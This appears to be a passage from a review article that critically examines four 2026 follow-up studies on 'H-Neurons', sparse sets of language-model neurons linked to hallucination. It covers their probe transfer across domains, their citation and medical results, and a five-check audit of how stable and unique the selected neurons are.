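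The study's main weakness is that it does not report the same test on random neurons. General damage could make a model overlook a false premise or abandon a correct answer. It is a less likely explanation for the other two results, because a damaged model should be worse at picking out the prompt's false claim or writing usable instructions for something harmful. The researchers acknowledge that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination well.

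### Where the neurons come from

Chat models first learn to predict the next token of ordinary text (pre-training) and then learn to answer users (instruction tuning). The researchers applied the probes from the instruction-tuned models, without retraining, to the pre-trained versions of the same models. The probes ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than chance in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models.

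They also measured how much tuning had changed each neuron's weights and ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1), so an average rank of 0.5 would be typical. H-Neurons had an average rank of about 0.97 in Mistral-Small. For the Gemma and Llama models, the researchers report only that the average was above 0.58.

The transfer is good evidence that the neurons' link with wrong answers existed before tuning. The researchers also suggest that pre-training causes hallucination because it rewards fluent text whether or not it is true, but their experiments do not test this. A model could learn to detect unfamiliar topics in pre-training and only later learn to answer anyway.

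### Six domains, five models

The original study tested its probes mainly on other factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, used much more varied tasks. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained an L1 probe on each of six domains, then tested every probe on every domain. Average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain a probe was trained on and 0.563 on the others. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.29 in every model.

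| Training domain | Task | Same domain | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Open questions | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Choose one of five holdings | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Label a phrase's sentiment | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | Choose one of four answers | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Morality | Two-way judgement | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Code | Vulnerable or not | 0.585 | 0.507 |

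Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but the tasks also differ between domains. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, so mislabelling the sentiment of a financial phrase counted the same as inventing a fact. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. The researchers suggest that both domains require structured reasoning, but law and science are also the only two multiple-choice tasks with more than three options.

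Some probes ranked the answers backwards. In Nemotron-4B, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, too far below 0.5 to be chance even with only 66 test examples. The researchers take this as a sign that neurons linked to errors in one domain are linked to correct answers in another. For tasks with two possible answers, the explanation may be simpler. If a model says "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morality, neurons that register a "yes" will predict errors on code and correct answers on morality.

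Individual results in this study are imprecise. Test sets had 26 to 264 examples, and the finance probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in a robustness analysis. The average within-domain score is much more reliable, since it is about 0.79 in the robustness analysis.

The selected neurons also varied with the random seed and the prompt. When the researchers retrained each probe with five random seeds, the average Jaccard index between the selected sets was 0.467, so two sets of equal size would share about 64% of their neurons. Asking Phi-3.5-mini to think step by step on general questions raised the number of selected neurons from 71 to 171.

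Finally, Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons in three of the models. Setting them to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by less than 0.1. Neither change was statistically significant. As Vaddi and Vaddi point out, *H-Neurons* measured compliance rather than the rate of factual errors, so this doesn't contradict the original result.

### Neurons for invented citations

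In a more favourable follow-up, *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B write citations and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier) separately. They used CETT with an elastic-net probe, and kept the positive-weight neurons that the probe selected in more than 60% of 20 random half-samples. Out of 1.77 million neurons, this left 224 for wrong titles, 78 for wrong authors and 30 to 129 for each of the other fields. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed, so chance alone doesn't explain the selection.

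Even parts of the same citation seem to have separate signals. Dense probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the citation field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Format is less likely to explain this gap than it was in the six-domain study, although a title and a year are still very different text.

Zeroing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and zeroing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Both gains are small, about six citations each out of at most 100. They are also not very specific, since zeroing the year neurons raised author accuracy almost as much, to 23.2%. Zeroing the year or venue neurons lowered accuracy on those fields, and zeroing the DOI neurons hardly changed DOI accuracy.

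Zeroing random neurons lowered title accuracy to 59.9%, a surprisingly large drop for so few neurons. The advantage of the selected neurons over random ones narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Amplifying the title neurons fourfold reduced title accuracy to 4.7%, but it evidently damaged the whole citation, since author accuracy fell to zero and DOI accuracy fell from 54.6% to 2.4%.

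### Medical questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them adapted for medicine. They pooled about 21,000 answers from four collections of medical questions and ranked the neurons in each model's best layer by their individual AUROC. The top-ranked neurons clearly outperformed random ones from the same layer only in sets of fewer than about 50, and there was no difference in sets of about 300.

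The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a detector that uses only the collection each question came from. This AUROC follows from the error rates that the researchers report for each collection.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Collection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
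| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal is spread over many neurons. However, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA were wrong on over 70% of exam questions but on fewer than 8% of those in the largest research collection, so a probe for either model could get nearly its whole score by recognising which collection a question came from. The collections differ so obviously that many neurons probably respond differently to them, which would help random sets of neurons score well. The conclusion is better supported for Llama-3.1-8B, whose probe scored far above what it could get by recognising the collection alone.

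Results from the same Llama model provide a check on the six-domain study. Probes transferred fairly well between two collections of medical exam questions (0.762 and 0.821), but poorly from those to expert-labelled questions about research papers (0.630 and 0.608). All of these questions are medical, so a change of subject can't be the only reason probes fail to transfer.

The L1 probes in this study kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of a single layer. That is far more than one in a thousand, but the number kept depends on the strength of the penalty and the amount of data. The Tsinghua researchers deliberately kept few neurons, and they had a tenth as many responses.

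Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.008 for randomly chosen neurons. None of the 16 combinations of model and collection showed a significant effect. Several combinations had fewer than 50 wrong answers in the test set. The researchers also changed neurons in only one layer, while H-Neurons can come from any layer.

### The five-check audit

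In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the selected neurons have substitutes, which none of the studies above did. They ran five checks on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They describe their aim as refining the original claim, not refuting it.

Cavus and colleagues first repeated the selection separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. For Gemma, it kept only two to nine of 348,160 neurons each time, with AUROCs of 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628. They say detection was better than in the original study on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare AUROC minus 0.5 with the original's gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different quantity. Comparing accuracy in both studies gives mixed results. Their TriviaQA probe was 71% accurate on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open, averaged over the two classes,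 while the original scored 77%, 71% and 71%. The labels also differ, because Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer.

Three of the checks test whether the selected neurons are unique. The table gives the results for Gemma from a second TriviaQA run that selected ten neurons.

| Dataset | Neurons | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Jaccard index between resamples | Also top-ranked by a dense probe |
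|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the probe left out. L1's choice among such neurons can be arbitrary. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so the partner may predict errors much less well. Replacing each selected neuron with its closest partner and testing the probe again would show whether the partners predict errors as well.

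**Stability.** Cavus and colleagues treat a Jaccard index below 0.7 as a warning, and all three datasets fall below it. This threshold is strict for such small sets, since replacing one neuron in a set of four lowers the index to 0.6. The observed values are far above chance, which is close to zero, but they come from only five resamples.

**Sparse and dense rankings.** A dense probe with L2 regularization ranked only 3 of the 22 neurons among its top units. L2 regularization spreads weight across correlated neurons, so the low overlap adds little to the correlation result.

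Zeroing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. MedGemma's accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with the selected neurons zeroed but rose to 50.4% with random ones. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have an effect beyond that of random ones. The evidence for this is thin, because their significance tests compare zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with zeroing random neurons, and in MedGemma the random neurons had the larger effect.

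Removing the neurons lowered accuracy, which also fits poorly with the idea that they produce errors, since removing them should then have raised it. The drop could still fit over-compliance, if a less compliant model declines to answer more often and so makes fewer lucky guesses. But doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, and the researchers did not measure refusals.

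**Other datasets.** In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ selections and in MedGemma's BioASQ selection. Neuron 3593 in layer 26 also recurred across datasets and models. Random draws from 348,160 neurons would almost never produce such overlaps, but some neurons may vary so much that they tend to be selected under L1 regardless of the labels. Repeating the selection with shuffled labels would test this possibility. The researchers did not zero either neuron individually.

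Every probe still scored above chance on the other two datasets, with an AUROC between 0.626 and 0.868. The probe trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap. This is strong evidence against treating any one list of neurons as the location of hallucination. It also supports the original finding that a few neurons chosen on one set of factual questions can predict errors on another.

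### The experiment nobody repeated

None of the four follow-ups repeated the compliance tests, which are the original study's main evidence that H-Neurons influence behaviour. The follow-ups measured whether answers or citations were correct, so their finding of little or no effect neither confirms nor refutes that claim.

The re-examinations also used smaller models. Three used models with at most 8 billion parameters and the fourth intervened on one with 32 billion, while the original study included one with 70 billion. A direct replication would use a large model and the same four tests to compare the effects of scaling the H-Neurons, random neurons from the same layers, and the neurons most correlated with the H-Neurons. If the random neurons had no effect but the correlated ones raised compliance as much as the H-Neurons did, the H-Neurons' influence would be real, but the selection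 of those particular neurons would still be arbitrary.
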